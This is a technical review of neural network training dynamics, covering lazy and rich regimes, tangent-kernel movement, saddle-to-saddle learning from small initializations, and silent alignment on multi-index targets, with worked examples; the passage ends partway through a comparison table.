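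‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1,

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Multiplying the model by α multiplies the second derivative by α and the denominator by α², so the ratio falls as 1/α if the starting error stays bounded. For the two-layer network they bound the ratio, up to constants, by 1/√m + 1/(cm). At width 10,000 this comes to 0.02 for the 1/√m scaling and about 1 for the 1/m scaling. The test works in only one direction, since a network with a large ratio can still turn out to be lazy.

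### One network, two kinds of training

Simon and colleagues reproduce a demonstration from Chizat and colleagues that varies only the output multiplier. A "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learns to copy a "teacher" with three, on two-dimensional inputs. The multiplier is α/200, so by the estimate above, each neuron should move by about 1/α. At α = 30 that is 0.03, and the student's weights indeed barely move while the loss falls. At α = 0.1 the weights grow substantially and gather around the teacher's three directions. The estimate is crude here because it relies on a fixed kernel, and large movements change the kernel.

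In the original version, Chizat and colleagues changed the size of the starting weights instead. With the ReLU activation this has a similar effect, since doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. They used 20 neurons and 15 training points, and paired neurons with opposite output weights to make the starting output exactly zero. Networks with small and large starting weights both reached nearly zero training loss, but only the one with small weights learned the teacher's directions. With 100-dimensional inputs and 1,000 training points, the test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it matched that of the fixed-kernel model.

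A further experiment used multipliers from 1 to 10 million on VGG-11, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. Accuracy dropped as the multiplier grew, then levelled off. In a separate comparison of widened networks, VGG-11 scored 89.7% on test images with standard training and 61.7% with lazy training. A ResNet, another common image classifier, scored 91.0% and 56.7%. Two older methods that don't learn features scored 82.3% and 84.2%.

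Some of the gap comes from slow optimization rather than the lack of learned features, because the lazy networks also failed to fit their training images, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on them. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to kernels with a very wide range of eigenvalues, which make some components of the error decay too slowly to fit in a reasonable time. They also cite a lazy convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that avoids the problem and reaches 77.4% without data augmentation.

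### What theories of the rich limit compute

When c = 1/m, the output is an average over neurons. In the limit of infinite width it depends only on the distribution ρ of the pairs (a, w), and not on what any particular neuron does. With time rescaled by m, a neuron with weights θ = (a, w) moves at velocity

v(θ) = Σ r(xᵢ) ∇[aφ(w·xᵢ)],

where the gradient is with respect to θ. Neurons influence each other only through the residuals. The distribution then flows like a fluid,

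∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv),

and researchers call this the mean-field limit. It describes features directly, because a concentration of ρ around some direction w means that many neurons now respond to that direction. Chizat and colleagues point to an earlier proof that this flow reaches a global minimum if the starting weights are diverse enough. A lazy network with too few neurons, by contrast, can stop at a local minimum. The equation is hard to solve directly for realistic inputs, as ρ has one dimension for every weight of a neuron.

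For deeper networks, the corresponding recipe is the maximal-update parameterization, which Simon and colleagues trace to work from 2020 and 2021. It divides the output by an extra factor of the square root of the width and adjusts the learning rates so that every hidden layer keeps learning as the network widens. Engineers also use it to carry learning rates and similar settings from small networks to large ones.

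In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) derive equations for this rich limit in networks of any depth. Their networks have an output multiplier of 1/(γ₀m), so γ₀ is the same quantity as the 1/(cm) above and is roughly how far each neuron moves. Setting γ₀ to zero gives lazy training, and setting it to 1 gives the same feature dynamics as the maximal-update recipe.

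Instead of following weights, the theory follows two tables for each layer. The feature kernel Φ is the average over neurons of the product of their activations, for each pair of inputs and each pair of times. The gradient kernel G is the same average for the signals g that pass backwards through the network. Multiplying each layer's Φ by the next layer's G and adding up the products gives the neural tangent kernel. The input h that a typical hidden neuron receives satisfies

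h(x, t) = u(x, t) + γ₀ ∫ Σ [A(x, t; xᵢ, t′) + r(xᵢ, t′) Φ(x, t; xᵢ, t′)] g(xᵢ, t′) dt′,

where the integral runs from 0 to t and Φ belongs to the layer below. The first term, u, is Gaussian noise whose covariance is that same Φ. The second term accumulates what the neuron has learned from past errors. A is a correction for the fact that the same starting weights carry signals in both directions. The backward signals obey a similar equation.

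The kernels determine how neurons behave, but they are themselves determined by averages over neurons. Bordelon and Pehlevan handle this circular dependence by guessing the kernels, sampling neurons from the equations, recomputing the kernels from the sample, and repeating until the recomputed kernels match the previous ones. This approach, known as dynamical mean-field theory, comes from physics.

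The hidden layer's kernel has an explicit solution for a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated training inputs of equal size. The kernel grows only along the direction of the targets, from 1 to √(1 + γ₀²y²), where y is the length of the target vector. For y = 1, the final value is 1.00005 at γ₀ = 0.01, which corresponds to the lazy scaling at width 10,000, and 1.41 at γ₀ = 1 for any large width. The exact solutions for unbalanced linear networks show the same transition from lazy to rich, with the imbalance λ corresponding to 1/γ₀.

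### How well the rich theory matches trained networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan compared their predictions with a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The theory matched the distribution of the neurons' inputs before and after training, and the kernels of every layer over time. When they varied the width, the agreement became nearly perfect at about 500 neurons. In a linear network with five hidden layers, simpler approximations, including the fixed kernel, agreed with the full theory near γ₀ = 0 but failed as γ₀ grew.

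The match is impressive because the theory has no constants fitted to the run, but the training set has only ten images. The width comparison also uses the cosine between kernels, which is CKA without the centring, so errors in weak features would hardly affect it.

The theory would be difficult to test on a full dataset because the number of operations grows as the cube of both the number of examples and the number of time points. With 100 time points, ten images require about a billion operations, while all 50,000 training images would require about 10²⁰. The derivation also isn't fully rigorous, and it assumes that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed as the width grows.

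In a more realistic setting, Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the prediction that networks of different widths should behave alike if they share the same γ₀. They trained convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels per layer to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. At matched γ₀, the two widths had nearly the same loss curves and last-layer kernels. As predicted, networks with larger γ₀ trained faster and their kernels moved more.

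### How far the kernel moves in practice

The tangent kernel of a network close to the lazy limit hardly changes during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how much the kernel changes in practical image classifiers, mainly a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They defined the distance between two kernels as one minus the cosine between them. The kernel changed very quickly over the first two or three epochs (passes through the data), and then slowly but steadily. It kept changing even when the learning rate stayed constant.

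To test whether the kernel's changes were useful, Fort and colleagues also trained the network normally up to some epoch and then froze the kernel for the rest of training. Freezing it after three or four epochs led to at most a third of the error obtained with the starting kernel. Freezing it between epochs 30 and 90 worked about as well as the full 200 epochs of normal training.

A follow-up experiment replaced the frozen kernel with ordinary training at a very low learning rate, starting from the same epoch. This still did better than the frozen kernel if the switch came within the first few epochs. So small steps alone don't make the fixed-kernel solution accurate at this width, although gradient flow might still describe this early phase.

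Later measurements broadly agree that the kernel moves early in training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points for 800 epochs. Most of the change comes in the first 50 epochs, and the kernel looks constant from about epoch 200. The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that the kernel stabilizes quickly, but the kernel it settles to differs from the one at initialization. The evidence also comes from only one run.

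*Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) measures kernel movement in convolutional networks with the same distance Fort and colleagues used, on 256 training images. The kernel moves further as depth increases relative to width. This agrees with Bordelon and Pehlevan's calculation that, when γ₀ is small, the relative change in the kernel is proportional to depth times γ₀², which becomes depth divided by width under the lazy scaling. But the ratio of depth to width alone doesn't determine the movement. The kernel also moves substantially in networks where it barely varies between random initializations, so a predictable initial kernel does not imply lazy training.

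The learning rate also affects how the kernel aligns with the targets. In the experiments in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), the kernel aligns fastest while the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, is falling. Large learning rates also shift this alignment towards the kernel's leading eigenvectors.

Fine-tuning may be a real case of nearly lazy training, because a pretrained network already has useful features. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are close to this regime during fine-tuning, and *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives a proof that the kernel stays stable if a pretrained transformer is wide enough. The proof doesn't show that any particular language model is wide enough.

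### The same loss curve with different features

A lazy network can bring its loss close to zero with almost no change in its features, so a falling loss is not evidence of feature learning. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024) strengthen this point in *Gradient flow in parameter space is equivalent to linear interpolation* by showing how to straighten the path of the outputs. Under ordinary gradient flow, this path is usually curved because the error decays faster along some eigenvectors of the kernel than along others.

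Let f be the vector of all outputs on the training data and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, so that K = JJᵀ. Chen and Muñoz Ewald multiply the gradient of the loss by the pseudoinverse of JᵀJ, a form of inverse that also exists for matrices without an ordinary one. If J has full rank, which requires at least as many weights as training outputs, this cancels the kernel. For the squared loss the outputs then obey

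df/dt = y − f, with solution f(t) = y + e^(−t)(f₀ − y).

If time is rescaled to u = 1 − e^(−t), the outputs are f = (1 − u)f₀ + uy, so they move in a straight line at constant speed from their starting values f₀ to the targets y.

Despite the paper's title, ordinary gradient flow does not generally follow this line. The paper connects the two flows through a continuous family of flows with the same stationary points, but two flows that start at the same point can still end at different stationary points.

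Under the adapted flow, the loss curve depends only on the starting outputs and the targets, as long as J keeps full rank. Two networks with the same starting outputs therefore have identical loss curves, even if one keeps its hidden features and the other replaces them all. The adapted flow's kernel on the training data is also the same for both, since it remains the identity matrix throughout training. The difference would appear only in the hidden activations or in the outputs on new inputs.

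## Small starting weights: neurons that wait, align and grow

In the rich regime, many neurons move at once, and the equations for their joint motion are hard to solve. With much smaller starting weights, the motion becomes simpler again. The loss barely changes for a long time, drops when a neuron or group of neurons grows quickly, and then levels off again. Deep linear networks learn their modes this way. For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, a method now predicts which neuron grows next and when, but the proofs cover only a small part of the cases to which researchers apply it.

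### Why a network waits near zero

Suppose a single linear neuron has output awx, where x has variance one and the target is x itself. The loss is ½(1 − aw)². When a and w are both zero, the gradient is zero, because the derivative with respect to each weight contains the other weight as a factor. This point is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Setting both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.490, while setting them to 0.1 and −0.1 raises it to about 0.510. Gradient flow never moves if it starts exactly at the saddle point, and it moves slowly at first if it starts nearby, because the gradient is about as small as the weights.

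Larger networks have many saddles. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and an activation function φ that is zero at zero, such as ReLU or tanh. If all the weights of some neurons are zero and the remaining neurons have reached the best fit they can without them, the gradient is zero for every weight in the network. With H hidden neurons, there are 2^H ways to choose which ones to switch off, so the number of saddles can grow exponentially with H. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to a sequence of these points, and the loss plateaus near each one.

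### Dormant neurons turn before they grow

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) approximates this path with a procedure that alternates between two steps. In the network f(x) = Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x), θ = (a, w) denotes all the weights of one neuron. A neuron is dormant while its length ‖θ‖ is far below one, and active once ‖θ‖ reaches one. Here, a neuron's feature is the function φ(w·x) it computes, which depends mainly on the direction of w.

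The first step concerns the dormant neurons. They are too small to affect the residual r, so each one moves as though the other dormant neurons did not exist. What drives it is its utility,

U(θ) = E[r(x) a φ(w·x)],

which is the correlation between the neuron's output and the part of the target that the active neurons still get wrong. Gradient flow moves the neuron uphill in utility.

For small weights, the utility is proportional to a power of the length, ‖θ‖^κ. Linear, tanh and ReLU neurons have κ = 2, with one factor from a and one from w, and neurons that square their input have κ = 3. Let θ̄ be the direction of θ, a vector of length one. With a learning rate of one, the flow splits into

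dθ̄/dt = ‖θ‖^(κ−2) · (the slope of U along the unit sphere at θ̄),

d‖θ‖/dt = κ ‖θ‖^(κ−1) U(θ̄).

When κ = 2 and a neuron's length is 0.001, its direction turns at ordinary speed while its length changes at about a thousandth of that speed. By the time the neuron is large enough to lower the loss, its direction has largely settled on one with high utility. Much feature learning can therefore happen while the loss curve is flat.

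How long the neuron waits depends on the utility it accumulates. For κ = 2, the length equation integrates to

‖θ(t)‖ = ‖θ(0)‖ e^(S(t)), where S(t) is the integral of 2U(θ̄) from 0 to t.

The neuron becomes active when S reaches ln(1/‖θ(0)‖). Suppose two neurons start with length 0.001 and have constant utilities of 1 and 0.5. Since ln(1000) is 6.91, they activate at about 3.45 and 6.9, if the first activation doesn't change the second neuron's utility. Starting at length 0.000001 doubles the logarithm and therefore both times. The threshold length of one is a convention, and lowering it to a half would make the first activation only 0.35 earlier.

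With κ = 3 the wait is far longer. A neuron with a utility of 1 waits for a time of (1/‖θ(0)‖ − 1)/3, which is 333 for a starting length of 0.001 and about 333,000 for 0.000001. The neuron also turns more slowly, because its turning speed is now proportional to its length. Kunin and colleagues show that as the starting weights shrink, the fraction of the wait spent on alignment goes to zero for κ = 2 but not for larger κ. A formula that treats alignment as instantaneous therefore gives only a lower bound on the activation time for larger κ.

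The second step begins when a neuron activates. All the active neurons then follow gradient flow on the loss together until they settle, and the loss drops. The new fit changes the residual, which gives every dormant neuron a new utility. Each dormant neuron keeps the direction and length it has reached, so it starts the next wait with some of its growth already done. An active neuron that shrinks back towards zero becomes dormant again. The procedure ends when no dormant neurons remain or the network reaches a minimum.

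### How the first activation changes the second

The second activation time of 6.9 is usually wrong, because fitting the first feature changes the residual. The size and sign of this effect depend on the data. Suppose neuron 1 receives only the input x₁ and neuron 2 receives only x₂, both inputs have variance one, and both neurons are linear and already aligned. The utility of neuron i is then half the absolute value of E[r(x)xᵢ]. In each row below, the target is chosen so that the starting utilities are 1 and 0.5, and only the correlation between the inputs differs. The times are calculated as if each refit were instantaneous.

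| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Target | Loss before and after the first drop | Second neuron's new utility | Second activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x₁ + x₂ | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 2x₁ | 2, 0 | 0 | never |
| −0.5 | 3.33x₁ + 2.67x₂ | 4.67, 2.67 | 1 | 5.2 |

At time 3.45 the second neuron has grown to about 0.03 in every row. In the middle row it grew only because x₂ correlates with x₁, and that correlation is no longer useful once the network has fitted x₁. In the last row, the negative correlation halved the second neuron's utility until the first neuron was active. Ranking neurons by their starting utility therefore predicts only the first activation, and finding the rest of the order requires running the procedure.

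The times in the table are rough for a starting length of 0.001, because a drop takes about one unit of time, a significant fraction of the 3.45 wait. Making the plateaus twice as long relative to the drops requires squaring the starting length.

### What has a proof

The network in the table is a diagonal linear network, in which each hidden neuron connects to only one input. For this architecture, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) derive the whole path of gradient flow in the limit where the starting scale α goes to zero, in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*. At any fixed time, a network with a small enough α is still stuck at the origin, so they speed up time by a factor of ln(1/α). In this accelerated time, the coefficients stay constant except for sudden jumps.

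The jumps are determined by a running total of E[r(x)xᵢ] over time for each input xᵢ. The coefficient of xᵢ stays at zero until this total reaches +1 or −1, and then it can become nonzero with that sign. After each jump, the coefficients that can be nonzero take the values that minimize the loss while the others stay at zero. The path ends at the minimizer of the loss with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The only assumption about the data is that the inputs avoid certain exact geometric coincidences, which is true with probability one for data drawn from a continuous distribution.

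The theory also covers features that a network learns and then drops. In Pesme and Flammarion's two-dimensional example, the target is −0.2x₁ + 2x₂, and the coefficients move from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). The saddles they list correspond to input variances of 1 and 0.1 and a covariance of 0.2, up to a common scale. With those values, the rule puts the jumps at 5, 6.7 and 23.3 in accelerated time.

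The network first gives x₁ a coefficient of the wrong sign, because x₁ is correlated with x₂ and varies more. The conserved quantity a₁² − w₁² is tiny here, so both weights must shrink back to about their starting size before their product a₁w₁ can change sign. The running total for x₁ must then move from +1 to −1, twice as far as for a first activation. This is partly why the last wait is so long.

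Kunin and colleagues prove that, for diagonal linear networks, their procedure visits the same saddles at the same times as Pesme and Flammarion's rule when α goes to zero, so it describes gradient flow exactly in that limit. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) looks for the mechanism behind such paths, using a three-layer network as an example. It studies sets of weights that gradient flow can't leave, for any data and any sufficiently smooth loss function. The simplest such set is the one where a neuron's weights are all exactly zero.

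Kunin and colleagues conjecture that fully connected linear networks with one hidden layer learn perpendicular hidden directions one at a time. They use directions rather than individual neurons because rotating the hidden layer mixes the neurons without changing the function. Each step of their procedure adds the direction that matches the largest singular value of the loss gradient, then finds the best fit with the new number of directions. The conjecture gives the loss on every plateau and the time of every drop for inputs with any full-rank covariance. In their simulations, the formulas match well whether or not the input covariance aligns with the task.

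*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves part of this. It shows that a two-layer linear network with starting scale ρ stays near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), then reaches the next in a time of order one. In accelerated time, a mode with singular value σ appears at 1/(2σ). The conjectured times are more complicated because each step changes the singular values that govern the remaining modes.

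Gradient flow leaves out the noise of small batches, but this noise doesn't seem to disrupt the sequence in linear networks. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) model the noise separately for each mode and find that it peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. Their derivation requires aligned and balanced weights, but their experiments qualitatively support the result without them.

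The support is weaker beyond linear networks. Kunin and colleagues apply the procedure to a simplified transformer with linear attention and to quadratic networks that learn Fourier features, using theorems, simplifying assumptions and simulations. They have not proved in general that the procedure approaches gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero, and they say this may be false in some settings.

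### From a staircase to a slope

Natural images are one setting where the staircase can disappear. Kunin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on a subset of CIFAR-10, starting from extremely small weights. For several hidden widths, they compared the loss under gradient descent with the sequence from a numerical version of their procedure. As the width changed, the loss curve went from a visible staircase to what they call a "slide". They also note that loss curves on natural data often have no visible steps, even with very small starting weights.

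The loss does fall in steps in some larger networks, although training curves don't usually look like this. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, cite earlier experiments with residual networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers in which steps appeared at certain initialization scales or strengths of feature learning.

Kunin and colleagues reply that a smooth loss curve may consist of many small steps. If many dormant neurons reach the threshold at nearly the same time, their refits overlap and the total loss looks smooth. The researchers connect this to work on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's loss and its size or training data. That work explains the smooth trends as the sum of many separate transitions.

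The loss curve alone can't test this reply, since a sum of enough small steps can approximate any decreasing curve. Tracking the length of each neuron can't test it either, because the growth equation for a ReLU neuron, with r as the residual of the whole network, is exact under gradient flow whether or not training happens in steps. The procedure works out the sequence in advance by assuming that the active neurons settle before the next one activates. Overlapping transitions violate this assumption, so although the reply may well be correct about why the curve is smooth, it leaves the method with much less predictive power.

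One test would be to shrink the starting weights further. For ReLU neurons this lengthens only the waits, so overlapping steps should eventually separate. However, the weights required can be extremely small. Two neurons with constant utilities of 1 and 0.95 activate one time unit apart, about as long as a drop lasts, only if they start with a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is difficult to check because the learning rate must also approach zero.

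An easier test would measure how much each feature predicted by the procedure contributes to reducing the loss. If the reply is right, each contribution should appear in a step near its predicted time, even when the total loss falls smoothly. Researchers would need to choose the features before looking at the run, because a search through enough directions afterwards would probably find some that change in steps.

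### The first escape in deeper networks

The procedure applies only to networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, a neuron's effect on the output depends on small weights in other layers, so the neurons no longer have separate utilities. Work on deeper nonlinear networks has mostly focused on how they leave the first saddle, at the origin.

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, treat all the network's weights as a single vector. In a ReLU network with L weight matrices and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^L. The split into direction and length therefore works for the whole network, with L in place of κ, and the direction again settles while the weights are small. An escape direction is one that gradient flow preserves near the origin while the length grows, and the length grows faster along some escape directions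 than others.

In the fastest one, the deeper layers are close to rank one, so they represent every input along nearly the same direction. In the ℓ-th layer, the first singular value is larger than the second by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), up to constants. This guarantee is weak for networks of ordinary depth, because going sixteen times deeper only doubles the guaranteed factor. The same theorem shows that the ReLU has little effect in the deeper layers, so the network is nearly linear there.

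The early layers can carry more than one direction. Bantzis and colleagues construct an example with eight points evenly spaced on a circle, whose loss gradients alternate in sign. For a ReLU network with three weight matrices, the fastest escape direction with rank one in every layer has a speed of about 0.414. They found another with speed 0.5, whose first layer has rank two because it compares the size of the two input coordinates. In their experiments, the faster kind of direction appeared more often in wider networks.

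Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights, and the loss showed two distinct plateaus. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training. This fits their conjecture that the number of directions in the middle layers increases from one saddle to the next, but their theorem covers only the first escape. The theorem also describes the fastest escape direction without proving that training finds it. This gap matters because finding that direction is computationally hard in the worst case, even for shallow networks. The plateaus were less distinct at depth four, so they suggest that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small weights for the loss to fall in clear steps.

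Rawal and DeWeese ask how long the first plateau lasts. They study networks with a single output and smooth activation functions that are zero at zero and have a positive slope there, such as tanh. The first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at an ordinary scale. A chain of single linear neurons shows the mechanism. If the r small weights are all equal to w, and the other weights and the input-target correlation contribute a factor of one, then while the output is small

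dw/dt = w^(r−1).

The table gives the time that w takes to grow from ε to 0.1.

| Small layers r | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

The main theorem extends this scaling to the full nonlinear network. The escape time is roughly constant for r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. Total depth changes only the constant factor, so the escape time of a 50-layer network in which only two layers start small grows logarithmically in 1/ε, as it does for a two-layer network.

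The proof relies on an approximate version of the conservation law for linear networks. With a general activation function φ, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers changes at a rate that depends on zφ′(z) − φ(z), where z is the input to a neuron. For a linear function or a ReLU, it is zero. For tanh it is about −⅔z³, which is negligible near the origin, so the layers stay nearly balanced until the network escapes it.

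The escape time is also inversely proportional to Γ = ‖E[y x]‖, the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and target. Γ is the length of a vector sum, so two strong features of the target can partly cancel and lengthen the plateau. Rawal and DeWeese tested this relationship on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, using both constructed targets and class labels. They fitted the constant of proportionality at one MNIST setting, and the resulting predictions closely matched the escape times at the other settings, including those on CIFAR-10. They did the same for two to five small layers, fitting one constant for each number of layers. The theory predicts how the escape time changes between settings, but predicting an actual time requires one measured run.

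During this escape, the network grows along one input direction, and its correlations with the target's different features rise together in fixed proportions, not in separate steps. This differs from the one-at-a-time picture because the architecture is different. For the target 2x₁ + x₂ with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a diagonal linear network learns x₁ and then x₂, because a separate neuron has to grow for each. A fully connected linear network with one output can combine the inputs in its first layer, so it learns the single direction (2, 1) in one step.

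At this point even a nonlinear network still computes a nearly linear function of its input. Rawal and DeWeese leave open how and when it later learns the nonlinear part of the target. Their theory also requires Γ to be positive, which excludes targets such as x₁x₂ with independent, symmetric inputs, where no linear function of the input correlates with the target.

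## Learning the right subspace while the loss stays flat

Researchers can't tell from the loss curve whether a network on a plateau is learning nothing or turning its neurons towards useful directions. They can find out by training it on a target that depends on only a few input directions, which they choose in advance.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

Such a target has the form y = g(Ux), where x has d coordinates, the r rows of U are the directions y depends on, and r is much smaller than d. This is called a multi-index model, and *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) calls the space spanned by those directions the principal subspace. If x has 1,000 coordinates and y = x₁x₂, the principal subspace is the plane spanned by the x₁ and x₂ axes. The inputs are usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution that is the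 same in every direction, so only the targets carry information about the subspace.

Finding the subspace greatly reduces the number of training examples needed. If g is a polynomial of degree p, methods with fixed features, such as regression with a fixed neural tangent kernel, need about d^p examples. Damian and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the target from about d²r + dr^p examples, under a condition on the target described below. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, and ignoring constants, that is about two million examples instead of a trillion. They update the hidden weights with one large gradient descent step and then train only the output weights, so the result isn't about gradient flow.

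To score recovery, we need a way to read off which input directions the network currently uses. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) provides one:

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where the gradient is with respect to the input, not the weights. For a unit vector z, the number zᵀGz is the average squared slope of the output along z. The top eigenvectors of G are therefore the input directions to which the output is most sensitive.

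Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, work out the AGOP for f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). The gradient is (1, 1) when both inputs are positive, (1, 0) or (0, 1) when only one is, and (0, 0) when neither is. If the four cases are equally likely, averaging the outer products gives

G = ¼ [2 1; 1 2],

with a semicolon between the rows. Its eigenvalues are ¾ along (1, 1) and ¼ along (1, −1). If x had fourteen more coordinates that f ignored, G would be zero along all of them, and its top two eigenvectors would span exactly the right plane.

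The alignment score used below is the squared cosine of the largest principal angle between the span of the top r eigenvectors of G and the true subspace. It is near one only if the network has learned every direction in that subspace. Multiplying f by a constant rescales G without changing its eigenvectors, so the score is meaningful even when the output is tiny.

### Silent alignment

Linear networks show how directions can change so long before the loss does. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, study the network f(x) = a·Wx with whitened inputs and target y = sβ·x, where β is a unit vector. Near zero the residual is almost the whole target, and gradient flow reduces to

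da/dt = s Wβ, dW/dt = s a βᵀ.

The part of W that responds to β is p = Wβ. Then da/dt = sp and dp/dt = sa, so a + p grows as e^(st) and a − p shrinks. The rest of W doesn't change.

Suppose s = 1, and a and p start perpendicular to each other, each with length 0.001. By time 3 both have grown about fourteenfold and point in nearly the same direction, but the network's coefficient on β is only about 0.0002, and the loss has fallen by 0.04%. The coefficient reaches half its final value at about time 7.3. If the starting length is 0.000001 instead, the coefficient reaches that point at about time 14.2, but a and p still grow fourteenfold and nearly align by time 3. Smaller starting weights therefore delay the fall in loss but not the alignment. Atanasov and colleagues use the term "silent alignment" for this alignment that happens before the loss falls noticeably.

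Once the weights have aligned, the neural tangent kernel of this network becomes

K(x, x′) = ‖a‖² [(β·x)(β·x′) + x·x′],

which counts similarity along β twice. From then on only the factor ‖a‖² changes. The trained network therefore computes the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel, up to an error that vanishes with the starting scale. So a network can learn features and still end up as a kernel method, with a kernel that the data have shaped.

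In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones, the kernel had aligned with the labels by about time 50, but the loss did not begin to fall until about time 300. Atanasov and colleagues found a similar order of events in a wide residual network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images.

If the inputs aren't whitened, the early push on W points along Σβ instead of β, where Σ is the input covariance. Suppose two inputs have variances 4 and 1 and the target weights them equally. The network first aligns with (4, 1), which is 31° away from (1, 1), and then has to turn toward (1, 1) while the loss is falling, so this part of the alignment isn't silent. In a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, the final kernel predicted the network's outputs less well the further the data were from white, though it still did much better than the initial kernel.

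Depth also weakens the separation between alignment and the loss drop. As the starting weights of a network with three or more layers shrink, the times of both grow at the same rate, so the gap doesn't widen in relative terms. Alignment still came first in the simulations.

### When there are many directions to find

The network in the example above has one direction to learn. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* also treats networks whose input, hidden and output layers all grow in proportion, so the number of directions grows with them. As the starting scale ρ goes to zero, the network's singular subspaces turn towards those of the target in a time that doesn't depend on ρ, while the loss stays at its initial value.

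How fast they turn depends on the gaps between singular values. The error in the subspace of the strongest k modes, measured as a squared distance, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(σₖ − σₖ₊₁)t). A gap of 0.5 gives e^(−t), but a gap of 0.01 gives only e^(−0.02t). In high dimensions the singular values usually crowd together, so the gaps nearly vanish. If the hidden layer is too narrow to fit all the target's modes, it must keep some and drop others of almost equal strength, and the error falls only as 1/t. If the layer can fit them all, the error falls exponentially.

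The strengths grow later, from the largest singular value down. With few modes the loss falls in steps, as before, but with infinitely many the steps merge into a smooth curve. Here a smooth loss curve is proved to consist of many small transitions, which Kunin and colleagues could only suggest for natural images. The proof assumes whitened inputs, an output layer that starts at exactly zero, and a first layer with perpendicular columns of equal length. The paper argues that the early turn should still happen without whitening, since the input covariance drops out of the equations near zero. The turn would then be towards the correlations between inputs and targets, which Atanasov and colleagues' analysis shows may not be the final directions.

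### A nonlinear network on a plateau

A nonlinear network could turn its neurons towards the subspace and still have features of little use for the target. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, a single-author preprint from September, therefore measures alignment and usefulness separately. To measure usefulness, Kumar freezes the hidden layer at some point in training, scales every neuron's weights and bias to length one, and refits the output weights to minimize the squared error. The limit on the size of the output weights is the same at every checkpoint, and the refit does not affect training.

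The main theorem concerns two-layer ReLU and leaky ReLU networks in which all the weights and biases start small and train together. The target is an equal-weight sum of the same function applied to each of the r directions. That function can be the cubic (t³ − 3t)/√6 or certain averages of cubics damped by a Gaussian. The target's variance is one, so a network with zero output has a loss of one. Kumar proves that, with high probability, there is a moment fixed before the random start at which three things are true:

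- the loss has stayed within a chosen tolerance of one
- the alignment score has risen by at least ½
- the refit error has fallen by more than 0.399

Later in the same run, the loss falls below every value it had on the plateau.

The figure of 0.399 comes from two bounds. At the start, the neurons point in random directions, and a neuron's correlation with the target is at most about the cube of its overlap with the subspace. This bound is tiny in high dimensions, so refitting the output weights on the starting features leaves an error above 0.9999. At the later moment, the proof constructs output weights with an error just above 0.6.

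Small weights make the separation possible, as they do for the dormant neurons in Kunin and colleagues' procedure. The theorem's last claim is weak, however. For a cubic target with one direction and a ReLU network, it guarantees only that the final loss is below about 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁸. The actual drop may be far larger, but the theorem doesn't show that the network goes on to learn the target well.

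Kumar also ran simulations of networks with 16 inputs and 32 hidden neurons on 21 targets, with 50 random starts for each. One target was SiLU(x₁)x₂, scaled to have a mean square of one, where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. On this target, the mean alignment score rose from 0.028 to 0.986 by update 200 and the mean refit error fell from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss was still near one.

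| | Theorem | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | sum of cubic-like functions | SiLU(x₁)x₂ |
| Alignment at the start | at most 0.25 | 0.028 |
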